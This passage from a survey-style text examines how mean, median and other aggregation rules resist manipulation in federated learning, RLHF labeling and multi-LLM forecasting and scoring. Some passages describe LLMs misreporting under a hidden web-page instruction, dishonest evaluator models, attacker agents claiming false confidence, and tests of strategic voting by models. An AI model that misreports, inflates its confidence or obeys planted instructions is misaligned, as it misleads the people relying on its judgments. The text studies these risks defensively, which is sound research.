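Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces κ to the order of f/n, the best possible, for Krum and both medians. Mixing also improved accuracy in their experiments with images. However, it requires the server to compare every pair of gradients, and it is proven to help only when a small share of workers is Byzantine. Wang, Sheng and colleagues cite a condition under which mixing improves the guarantee of a rule with κ = 5 only if fewer than about 9 percent of workers are Byzantine.

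### When the mean beats the robust rules

All these guarantees allow a Byzantine worker to send any vector, but many real problems are milder. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies workers that follow the training procedure exactly but hold examples with false labels. For instance, some users of an email system might mark spam as legitimate to mislead its filter.

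Peng and colleagues assume that every honest worker's gradient is within ξ of the honest average and that every poisoned worker's gradient is within A of it. If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, the limit A keeps the mean within δA of the honest average, so the lasting squared error is of the order δ²A², even if most workers are poisoned. For a robust rule, the corresponding bound is ρ²ξ², where ρ now limits the rule's error as a multiple of the largest honest deviation. ρ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is below one third, and at least 1 when δ is above one third.

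The comparison depends on how A relates to ξ. For *softmax regression*, a simple classification method, Peng and colleagues prove that A is finite, because changing an example's label changes its gradient by only a limited amount. They also show that A and ξ are of the same order when each honest worker holds examples of only one class and examples have similar magnitudes. Then the mean's error is of the order δ²ξ², which no method that treats workers alike can improve on. The bound for the trimmed mean is of the order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². The extra factor is about 1.6 when 10 percent of workers are poisoned and 25 when 40 percent are.

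In their experiments, one of ten workers had false labels. The task was to classify handwritten digits or small color photographs.

| Data held by the workers | Result |
|---|---|
| Similar | The mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression; with neural networks, it and most other rules came close to training without an attack |
| Somewhat different | Robust rules did best for softmax regression; with neural networks, the mean was among the best |
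| One class per worker | The mean was the best rule throughout, but no rule matched training without an attack |

When each worker holds data for only one digit, a rule that excludes an unusual worker may exclude the only source of data on that digit. The mean includes every worker's report, so it keeps that data but also lets in a limited amount of false information.

Peng and colleagues' result does not make the mean safe in general. It applies because their attackers can change only labels, which keeps A small. If a worker can change the message itself, A has no limit and one worker can again set the mean to anything. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that an attacker who can alter training data freely may do as much harm as one who sends false gradients. The choice of rule therefore depends on what bad workers can change and how many there are.

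### Robustness is not strategyproofness

Byzantine robustness limits how far a minority can move the result from the average of the reports from workers who follow the procedure. The limit holds whatever the minority's goals are, even if it has none. Strategyproofness requires that no sender ever prefer the result of lying to the result of being honest, which a robustness guarantee does not ensure.

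A rule can therefore be robust and still reward misreporting. Suppose five workers compute 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13, and the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Honest reports give 10.3. The worker with 12 is a hospital that wants the result to be 12 because that suits its own patients. If it sends 20 instead, the server averages 8, 11 and 13 and gets 10.7, which the hospital prefers. The other four workers' values average 9.5, with a V of 7.25. The lowest possible κ for one Byzantine worker in five is 1/3, which still allows the result to be up to 1.6 from that average. The hospital's lie leaves the result 1.2 away, which is within the limit.

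Conversely, a strategyproof rule can lack any robustness, like the council's rule of always adopting the first member's report.

Under a strategyproof rule, honesty is each worker's best choice whatever the others send, but the robustness guarantees for the rules above require more than half of the workers to follow the procedure. If a rule gives every worker a reason to exaggerate, that majority may disappear even though no worker is faulty or hostile.

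## Training models on data from contributors who want to influence the result

Suppose several hospitals use federated learning to train a shared diagnostic model. One treats mostly children and wants the model to work well for them. This hospital has the same reason to exaggerate as a council member whose peak lies far from the average, even though it is neither faulty nor hostile.

### Scaling up one's own gradient

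Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, study participants, or *clients*, who care only about how well the model fits their own data. In their simplest example, each of N clients sends a number, the server averages them, and a client with the number μ₁ may multiply it by a factor c. If μ is the honest average and the data contain no noise, the client does best with

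c = 1 + N(μ₁ − μ)/μ₁.

The client then sends N·μ₁ minus the sum of the other numbers, which is the best response under the mean. For the council member who wants 90 when the honest average is 44, the factor is 3.56, so the report is again 320. Noise weakens the incentive to exaggerate, because scaling up a number also scales up its error. If the member's 90 were the true mean of noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 30, the best factor would be 3.2.

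In training, a client's gradient shrinks as the model approaches what that client wants. Suppose the council's grant is a model's only parameter, and each member's loss is the squared distance from their peak. If the member who wants 90 triples every gradient, that member counts three times, and training ends at (3 × 90 + 130)/7 = 57.1 instead of 44. A larger factor moves the result closer to 90 but never past it, so the member can exaggerate without knowing what the others want. Chen and Wang (2026) prove the general formula for this kind of problem in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*. They show that if one of N clients scales its gradients by a factor a, the distance between the result and what that client wants is eventually multiplied by N/(a + N − 1), which is 5/7 in this example.

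A client that exaggerates its gradients can lower its own loss while raising the losses of other clients. In a four-client example by Chakarov and colleagues, one client triples its gradients and lowers its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88. Another client's loss rises from 3.69 to 5.39, and the average loss rises from 2.47 to 2.62.

When all clients scale up their numbers, they can all end up worse off. Suppose the clients' numbers vary around a common value, which was itself drawn from a distribution centered on zero with the same spread. By Chakarov and colleagues' formula, every client in a large group then doubles its number in equilibrium. Averaging cancels the differences between clients but not the doubling, so the server arrives at twice the common value. Each client's expected squared error is double what it would be if everyone were honest.

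### Charging for large gradients

Chakarov and colleagues keep the mean but add payments. In each round, client i pays

C · (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients),

where mᵢ is the gradient it sends and C is a price that the server sets. If the result is negative, the client receives money. Three clients who send gradients of length 2 pay nothing. If one of them triples its gradient, it pays 32C and the other two receive 16C each. The payments always add up to zero, so the server cannot profit from them.

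The rule works because the charge grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit grows at most in proportion to it. Suppose a client adds a length d to its gradient and gains at most B·d from the effect on the model. The extra charge is at least C·d², so exaggerating can benefit the client only if d is below B/C, and the net gain is at most B²/(4C). Raising C can make this gain arbitrarily small, but not zero.

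This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness. It assumes that the other clients are honest, that each client's loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, and that a dishonest client lengthens its gradients or adds noise to them. Chen and Wang point out that the bound on a client's total gain also grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

Under this rule, honest clients also pay for having unusual data. If the children's hospital's honest gradient has length 3 and every other hospital's has length 1, the children's hospital pays 8C in that round. Chakarov and colleagues prove an upper limit on a client's total payment. The limit rises with the differences between clients and falls as the group grows.

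The researchers tested the rule on recognizing handwritten characters, judging the sentiment of tweets and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. One of three clients scaled up its gradients by a fixed factor. Without payments, this helped the client in all three tasks, though only marginally with the tweets. When the price was high enough, the client did worse the more it exaggerated. The researchers programmed the client to misreport, so the experiments don't measure how often real participants would try it.

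Chen and Wang designed a payment rule for networks without a server. Neighboring clients compare how abruptly their parameters change course between rounds, and the client with the more abrupt change pays the other. This bounds a client's total gain from lying, however long training lasts, and the model still converges to the best shared one. Stronger guarantees require higher payments. The rule does nothing against sabotage, since a saboteur who sends very small gradients might even earn money.

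### Payments compared with a median

When the model has a single parameter, the server could prevent this kind of exaggeration without payments by using the median gradient. Scaling up a gradient does not change whether it moves the parameter up or down, and training stops where equal numbers of gradients point each way. For the council, this happens at the median peak of 30, whatever scaling factors the members use.

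The effects of a real model's many parameters depend on one another, so clients' preferences over them are usually not separable. The coordinate-wise median is not strategyproof for such preferences. When Chakarov and colleagues repeated their experiments with this median, scaling up had less effect than under the mean, and payments still discouraged it.

The median also changes what the model learns. The server's goal is the lowest average loss, which in the council example means a grant of 44, but the median gives 30. As with the other robust rules, an honest minority can lose its influence. Payments avoid this problem, but the designer must know roughly how much clients value a better model and be able to bill them. That is more realistic for a few hospitals under contract than for millions of phone users.

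Clients can also train separate models instead of sharing one. In *SP-CACW* (2026), a client weights the other clients' gradients by how much they speed up its own training. This suits hospitals that can each use a different model, but not a public service that must apply the same rules to everyone.

### How one labeler can steer a language model

Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People called labelers see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a formula that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

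*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each labeler values a response by a weighted sum of its features. When comparing two responses, a labeler chooses the one they value more 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1 point, and 88 percent of the time if it is 2 points. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently, or fake a different one by choosing as someone with that preference would.

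Suppose response A scores ½ for brevity and ½ for warmth, while B scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for warmth. One labeler cares only about brevity and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. A method that maximizes total reward picks A, because its total is 1 and B's is ¾. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth by reporting a weight of −1 for it, A's apparent total falls to ½ and the method picks B. This raises the first labeler's reward from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second's from ½ to 0.

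The damage can be much greater. In another of the paper's examples, one labeler falsely claims a strong preference for a feature that no labeler cares about. The others' real preferences are so mild that this claim outweighs them all, and the method picks a response that is almost worthless to everyone. Labelers can also manipulate methods that maximize the reward of the worst-off labeler.

Requiring full strategyproofness can greatly reduce the total value labelers get from the chosen response. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite response worth 1 to them, all value the same second choice at 0.99, and care little for anything else. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but any one labeler's favorite is worth only about 1. An extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that use chance shows that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler, choose between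 two responses fixed in advance, or pick at random among such rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this impossibility by assuming that the language model can set every feature independently, anywhere between two limits. A labeler then wants each feature at one of its limits, depending only on whether their weight for it is positive or negative. Their algorithm takes a median of the labelers' weights:

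1. For each labeler, it finds the *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE), the weights that make that labeler's choices most probable.
2. Around each estimate, it marks out a region of weights that are also plausible given the data. The region shrinks as the labeler makes more comparisons.
3. It picks one set of weights from every labeler's region and takes the coordinate-wise median. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of plausible medians.
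4. It scores each possible behavior of the language model by the lowest reward that any of these medians would give it.
5. It selects the behavior with the highest such score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, keeps the algorithm from choosing a behavior that looks good only because the labelers made too few comparisons to reveal its faults.

If the algorithm had the exact reported weights, it would be strategyproof. The median weight for a feature is positive when most labelers report a positive weight, so the algorithm would in effect take a majority vote on each feature, and no labeler gains by voting against their own preference.

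But the algorithm has only a limited number of noisy choices to learn from. Suppose a labeler's true weight for brevity is 0.1 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the labeler answers honestly, the estimate has the wrong sign about 16 percent of the time. The labeler can almost eliminate this risk by exaggerating, answering as though the weight were 1.

With d features and n comparisons per labeler, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that lying gains a labeler at most an amount of the order

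κ·√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms. The factor κ is small when the comparisons cover everything the language model could be led to do. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

If labelers are honest, the model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

√(d/k) + k·κ*·√(d/n),

where κ* concerns only the behavior of the best model. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimation error. Going from 10 labelers to 40 halves the first term, but each labeler must then make 16 times as many comparisons just to keep the second from growing.

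### What labelers want and what they know

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that features are independent. Labelers care about the responses, not the reward model's weights, so their preferences over the weights need not be single-peaked. Suppose three labelers compare responses A and B again, with weights for brevity and warmth of (1, 0), (−0.2, 1) and (−0.2, −1). The medians are −0.2 and 0, so A scores higher. If the first labeler claims (1, −1), the medians become −0.2 and −1, and B, which that labeler prefers, scores higher. The median fails here because brevity and warmth come in fixed combinations, as they often do in real text.

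The labeler had to know the features and the other labelers' weights to find this lie. Small gains may not justify that effort, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a liar risks exposure. They still expect activists, companies and politicians to try to influence systems that recommend or remove content.

Labelers' choices also depend on what they believe about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single video of an AI agent's behavior significantly shifted the preferences people gave. Whoever prepares the labelers can therefore influence the result too.

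*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that labelers may be inattentive or ideologically motivated. It describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them against a known answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical and prefer to change the rule for combining reports.

### Majorities with mild tastes and minorities with strong ones

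Suppose 60 percent of labelers slightly dislike very simple language (weight −0.1) and 40 percent need it (weight 1). The weights and the model's setting for this feature can each range from −1 to 1. The table shows the average reward per labeler.

| Rule | Setting of the feature | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of honest weights | 1 | 0.34 |
| Mean when everyone exaggerates | −1 | −0.34 |
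| Median | −1 | −0.34 |
| Follow a random labeler for each prompt | −1 for 60 percent of prompts, 1 for the rest | −0.07 |

Under the median, the majority overrides this minority however strong the minority's need is, and switching to the mean protects the minority only as long as the majority honestly reports how little it cares.

More labelers would not help, although the error bound for the Pessimistic Median suggests that they should. The bound's first term relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average weight as the group grows. The lemma fails for skewed tastes like these, where the median stays at −0.1 and the average at 0.34.

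The last row of the table is close to ordinary RLHF, which pools all choices without recording who made them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that the resulting model gives every labeler the same expected reward as a model that follows a randomly drawn labeler on each prompt. Their proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that prompts in use resemble those in training. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, this procedure is strategyproof, because a labeler choosing between two responses cannot exaggerate, as with Kawamura's yes-or-no question. But a labeler who would honestly pick one response only 60 percent of the time can gain by picking it every time.

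Following random labelers can also lose almost all of the possible benefit when a small group strongly prefers something that a majority weakly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in any of four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The random-labeler rule lost only a limited share of the possible benefit in these datasets.

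Under each of three rules (pooled RLHF, random labelers and the highest total reward), some of the 2,387 people who compared language-model responses were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a designer can guarantee everyone a minimum by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it, though this lowers the average. The designer can identify these people only from labelers' own choices, so the guarantee gives labelers a new reason to misstate what would hurt them.

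## Combining the numerical judgments of language models

A developer can ask several language models, or one model several times, for a number such as the probability of an event. Each answer is a report, and the developer can combine the reports by taking their mean or median. Which works better depends on what is wrong with the reports.

### Independent errors, shared errors and misreports

Suppose five models estimate the chance that a bridge repair will finish on time. The true chance is 70 percent, and the estimates are 60, 66, 71, 73 and 80 percent. The errors are independent, so they largely cancel. The mean is 70 percent and the median is 71 percent.

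Now suppose all five models read the same news article, which wrongly reports that work has already begun, and each raises its answer by 15 points. The mean becomes 85 and the median 86, so neither rule corrects the error, just as neither could correct for a thick coat that made the ox look heavier to everyone.

A model can also misreport. Its operator may have told it to push the forecast down, or a stranger may have hidden an instruction in a web page that it reads. If the model that would have answered 73 answers 0 instead, the mean falls to 55.4 but the median only to 66. The median limits the effect of such misreports as long as most of the models are unaffected. If the hidden instruction reaches three of the five models and makes them all answer 0, the median is also 0.

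### Ten forecasts from one system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model independently search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The paper measures accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table shows the paper's results for ten forecasts per question.

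| Forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |

Combining the forecasts improved the score by about 0.004, but the three rules' scores differed by at most 0.0004. The choice between mean and median therefore hardly matters for honest forecasts from a single system.

A short calculation shows why. Let v be the variance of the system's answers from one run to the next, and let B be the score that the average of endlessly many runs would get. If the runs are independent, the mean of k runs has an expected score of

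B + v/k.

Setting this expression to 0.1182 for one run and 0.1140 for ten gives v of about 0.0047 and B of about 0.1135. The runs therefore typically scatter by only about 7 percentage points, so their mean and median lie close together. Unlimited runs would improve on the ten-run score by only 0.0005. The remaining 0.1135 comes from the unpredictability of the events and from errors that all the runs share.

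Alur and colleagues identify one such shared error in their models, which give answers too close to 50 percent. Since the direction of this error is known, a formula can correct it. They take the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), multiply it by √3 and convert the result back to a probability, which turns 70 percent into 81 percent and 30 percent into 19 percent. Applying this correction to the mean of the ten forecasts lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than combining the forecasts had brought.

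### Fifteen models that were worse than a coin

Errors might be more independent across models from different companies than across repeated runs of one model. In an encouraging early test in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve language models on each of 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 people.

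Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked fifteen models questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. The main comparison used 94 questions that were settled after all fifteen models' training data ended, so that no model could answer by remembering the outcome. The models also could not search for news. The mean of their forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

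The mean probably did better because it is less extreme when models disagree. Suppose five models answer 10, 20, 90, 90 and 90 percent about an event with a 50 percent chance of happening. The median of 90 has an expected Brier score of 0.41, while the mean of 60 has one of 0.26. Douven's models were too confident for how little they knew, whereas the AIA Forecaster's models, which could search, were not confident enough. The correction that helped the AIA Forecaster would therefore probably have made the forecasts of Douven's models worse.

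Douven also used logistic regression on 160 earlier questions to fit a separate weight for each model. This combination scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions, much better than the mean but only slightly better than always answering 50 percent. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

### How correlated errors limit an average

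The arithmetic of two forecasters explains both the negative weights and why an average can do worse than its best member. Suppose that neither forecaster is biased, that the better one has a typical error of a and the weaker one a typical error of b, and that c is the correlation between their errors. The squared error of their mean is on average

(a² + b² + 2abc)/4.

Averaging two forecasts gives a smaller expected squared error than using the better forecaster alone only if b² + 2abc is less than 3a², where a and b are the typical errors of the better and weaker forecasters and c is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the weaker forecaster's typical error can be up to 73 percent larger than the better one's before averaging makes the forecast worse than the better one alone. The limit falls to 30 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and to 11 percent with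 a correlation of 0.8.

Unequal weights can do better. If the two weights add up to 1, the best weight for the weaker forecaster is

(a² − abc)/(a² + b² − 2abc),

which is negative when c is greater than a/b. Let the typical errors be 10 and 20 points, with a correlation of 0.8. The weaker forecaster then gets a weight of −1/3 and the better one a weight of 4/3, which reduces the typical error from 10 points to 8.9. When both forecasts are too high, the weaker one is usually too high by more, so the gap between them gives a clue to the error in the better one.

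Douven's weights fit this account. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of its weight. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, nearly as well as using all fifteen weights. But that formula can only produce probabilities between 27 and 73 percent, so much of its advantage over the mean probably comes from staying close to 50 percent.

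A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast if its errors differ enough from those of the others. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. Alur and colleagues found that a combination with about two thirds of the weight on the market price scored 0.106.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, looked for such gains systematically. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, found the most accurate forecaster in each, and tested 1,121 pairs of weaker ones.

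| | Mean of the two | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groups where some pair matched or beat the best forecaster | 8 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the best forecaster | 6% | 28% |
| Pairs that did at least as well as both their members | 66% | 96% |

The first row shows the most favorable result, but it is the least useful to a designer because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from the same questions on which they scored them. A designer who picked a pair at random would have matched the best forecaster much less often. Part of the gain also came from rescaling, since the fitted weights did not have to add up to 1. In one successful pair they were 0.53 and 0.13, which lowered every forecast. Adjusting one weaker model's forecasts, without a partner, matched the best forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups. The mean and median of two reports are the same, so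 these pairs cannot show which rule is better.

Fitted weights also don't discourage misreporting. A model with a weight of 0.5 can move a weighted average by up to 50 points, and a model with a negative weight can raise the average by reporting a lower number. The weights rely on the assumption that the models will keep reporting as they did on the questions used for fitting.

### When the best single model wins

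In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), language models predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. Each model compared the projects two at a time, and the projects were ranked by how many comparisons they won. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised, where 1 would be a perfect match.

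Combining models usually made the ranking worse. Csaszar and colleagues put each model's scores on a common scale and added them up, which ranks the projects in the same order as taking the mean. The three best models together reached a correlation of about 0.69, and larger groups also fell below 0.74. One pair of strong models reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The best human investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45, and adding that investor to the best model reduced the correlation to 0.67.

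The arithmetic above predicts this pattern when models differ in accuracy and make similar mistakes. All the models read the same standardized summaries, so anything a summary left out or made too attractive could mislead all of them. Csaszar and colleagues did not test a median, which could not have corrected a mistake that most of the models made.

However, the best model was only known once fundraising had ended. With 30 projects, the differences between the leading models were too small to distinguish from chance. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with their ranking in the first. A designer who must choose a model in advance may pick the wrong one, and averaging the models' judgments limits the damage.

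### Evaluators that score other models' answers

Misreporting matters more when money depends on the result. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which strangers' computers run language models, while other computers, the evaluators, score the answers from 0 to 10. The combined score determines how much the network pays for an answer. The researchers work for a company in this field.

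They first compared the rules without any attack, using five evaluators and 2,000 answers. As a stand-in for true quality, they measured how many words each answer shared with a reference answer. The mean score's correlation with this measure was 0.581, and the median's was 0.748. One of the five evaluators was badly unsuited to the task and tended to score worse answers higher. The median came close to the best single evaluator, at 0.754, and using it doesn't require knowing which evaluators are good.

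The researchers then simulated attacks in which four of the five evaluators gave false scores. The table shows how much the average payment for answers changed, so figures closer to zero are better.

| False scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large errors in either direction | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Always too low | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Always too high | +39.3% | +44.9% |

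The median did worse than the mean when the false scores all erred in the same direction. Only one evaluator was honest, and the network drew three for each answer, so at least two of the three were always dishonest and the middle score was usually false. The mean gave the honest evaluator a third of the weight whenever it was drawn. A trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, since dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one.

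Tian and colleagues also tried giving less weight to evaluators whose scores often differed from the combined score. Under attack, this weighting did no better than the plain mean, partly because the dishonest evaluators helped set the combined score with which the network compared everyone's scores.

### A geometric median of scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs, in which some models write answers and others rate each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' lists of five scores. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

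On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. A simulated voting system that accepts a proposal once a two-thirds majority prefers it to their own answers was right 64 times, and one that requires only a simple majority was right 50 times. This comparison shows the advantage of ranking all the answers over accepting the first one with enough votes, but it does not test the geometric median against another way of combining scores.

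In a separate example, Jo and Park tested how many dishonest evaluators the system can tolerate. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of which came from a dishonest model. They then added dishonest evaluators that gave this answer 100 points in total and every other answer 0. The geometric median still selected a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators out of 14, but selected the dishonest model's answer with seven out of 15.

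We can calculate from the evaluators' total scores when the mean would have failed. The honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the dishonest model's answer 181. Each dishonest evaluator adds 100 points to the second total and none to the first, so the mean would have failed with six dishonest evaluators, when the second total reaches 781. That is only one fewer than it took for the geometric median to fail.

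An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood all seven dishonest evaluators. Every honest evaluator gave the best answer at least 66 points and the dishonest model's answer at most 39. Because eight of the 15 evaluators are honest, each answer's median score must fall within the range of its honest scores, so the best answer still scores higher than the dishonest model's answer. The geometric median is less secure in this case because the honest evaluators disagree about the five criteria. They pull it in somewhat different directions, so their pulls partly cancel, while the dishonest evaluators all pull the same way. Jo and Park note that widely scattered honest scores make the system easier to attack.

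### Confidence that an attacker can claim

Some systems give more weight to models that report higher confidence. Galton complained that the average gives cranks power in proportion to their crankiness. Weighting by reported confidence has a similar flaw, because a dishonest model can increase its weight by claiming to be certain.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a system of this kind against one that ignores stated confidence. Each group had four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker, which sent poor answers and claimed complete confidence. In their own method, each model rates the answers it receives, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The group repeats this for six rounds.

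On 100 mathematics problems, the group's majority vote was right 79 to 80 percent of the time under this method, depending on which models could communicate, and 35 to 43 percent of the time when models relied on stated confidence. The strong models had been right about 80 percent of the time before they exchanged any answers. This method preserved their accuracy, while relying on stated confidence cut it to between 41 and 50 percent.

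In a harder test, three of the seven members were attackers and the other four were copies of GPT-5.6-sol. Working alone, the copies solved every problem in a mathematics competition. After six rounds, the majority vote was right on 93 percent of the problems under the new method and on 10 percent under the confidence-based one. Under the new method, as with a median, a member cannot gain influence by making a more extreme claim. Neither method uses a median, though, since the models exchange written answers instead of points on a scale.

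### When the honest report is the outlier

Suppose that five models estimate the cost of repairing a bridge. Four read an inspection of the road surface and estimate 40, 41, 43 and 44. The fifth reads a diver's report on the foundations and estimates 90. The median is 43 and the mean is 51.6. If the foundations are failing, both figures are much too low, and the median is unaffected by how far the fifth estimate exceeds the others, even though it is the only one based on evidence about the foundations.

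Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, object to borrowing robust rules from distributed training because an honest specialist may stand out when it has evidence that the other models lack. In one of their tests, which divided the evidence among several models, removing an essential specialist changed the group's answer in 10 of 21 cases that it had gotten right. We cannot tell from the five numbers alone whether the report of 90 comes from a specialist or a saboteur.

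Some of the defenses already described make the problem worse. Tian and colleagues' network pays evaluators more when their scores are closer to the combined score, so an honest specialist loses money by disagreeing, and evaluators have a reason to guess what the others will say instead of giving their own view. The median's guarantee does not cover this motive, because it assumes that senders care only about the result. In Lee and colleagues' method, an overconfident model that is wrong may discard the correct answers it receives.

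A better response is to find out why the outlier disagrees. Alur and colleagues tried three ways of having a supervisor model look at the ten forecasts.

| Supervisor's task | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Read the forecasts and write a new one | 0.1168 |
| Search for facts that settle the disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first two did worse than the plain mean, at 0.1140, and Alur and colleagues observed that supervisors tended to give outliers too much weight. The third, which replaced the mean only when the supervisor was highly confident that new evidence had improved the forecast, did slightly better than the mean. However, a supervisor is not a fixed formula, so no theorem guarantees that it resists manipulation, and an attacker who can plant a false document may need to mislead only that one model.

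### Do model agents misreport strategically?

In all these attacks, the researchers decided in advance what the dishonest models would report. The attacks therefore didn't test whether a model would find a profitable misreport by itself. That question matters more when people send models to negotiate or vote for them.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to measure whether language models vote strategically. A model receives a ranking of the candidates to treat as its own preferences, along with everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, then casts a vote. Because the elections are small, a program can try every possible ballot and determine which ones would give the model a better result than an honest vote. The design has four models vote in 600 elections across five voting rules. Each model votes in every election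 four times, with instructions that encourage honesty, strategy, civic duty or expert judgment, for a total of 9,600 votes.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report how the exact program performs on these elections, as a baseline for later tests, but give no results for language models. The five rules choose among candidates and include neither the mean nor the median. The paper cites an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections. The networks learned to manipulate some voting rules much more easily than others, so the choice of rule can matter for artificial voters too. But results from networks trained specifically to manipulate do not show what a general-purpose language model would do.

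Alur and colleagues, Douven, and Tian and colleagues directly compared the mean and the median, using either honest forecasts or scores falsified by a fixed formula. Their comparisons therefore measure accuracy and resistance to attack, but not whether a model exaggerates more under the mean than under the median.

The method of trying every report would also work for the council. If five models are given the peaks 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90 and must report whole numbers from 0 to 100, a program has only 101 reports to check for each model. A fair test should count how often a model gains by misreporting, rather than how often it misreports. For example, the model that wants 70 gains by reporting 100 under the mean, but the same report makes no difference under the median.

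The benchmark also counts misreports in elections where no misreport can help. Such mistakes matter under the median because a model may fail to recognize that honesty is its best choice under a strategyproof rule. If instructions to "be strategic" lead the model whose preferred result is 30 to report 0, the median falls to 20, which is worse for that model and changes the result for everyone else.

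Senders are also easy to add when they are programs. If the owner of the model whose peak is 90 enters four more copies, the council has nine reports, and the median rises from 30 to 90, while the mean rises only from 44 to 64.4. The median remains strategyproof, because every copy reports its peak honestly. But that guarantee applies to a fixed list of senders, so a designer who opens the vote to programs must find another way to establish who may submit a report.
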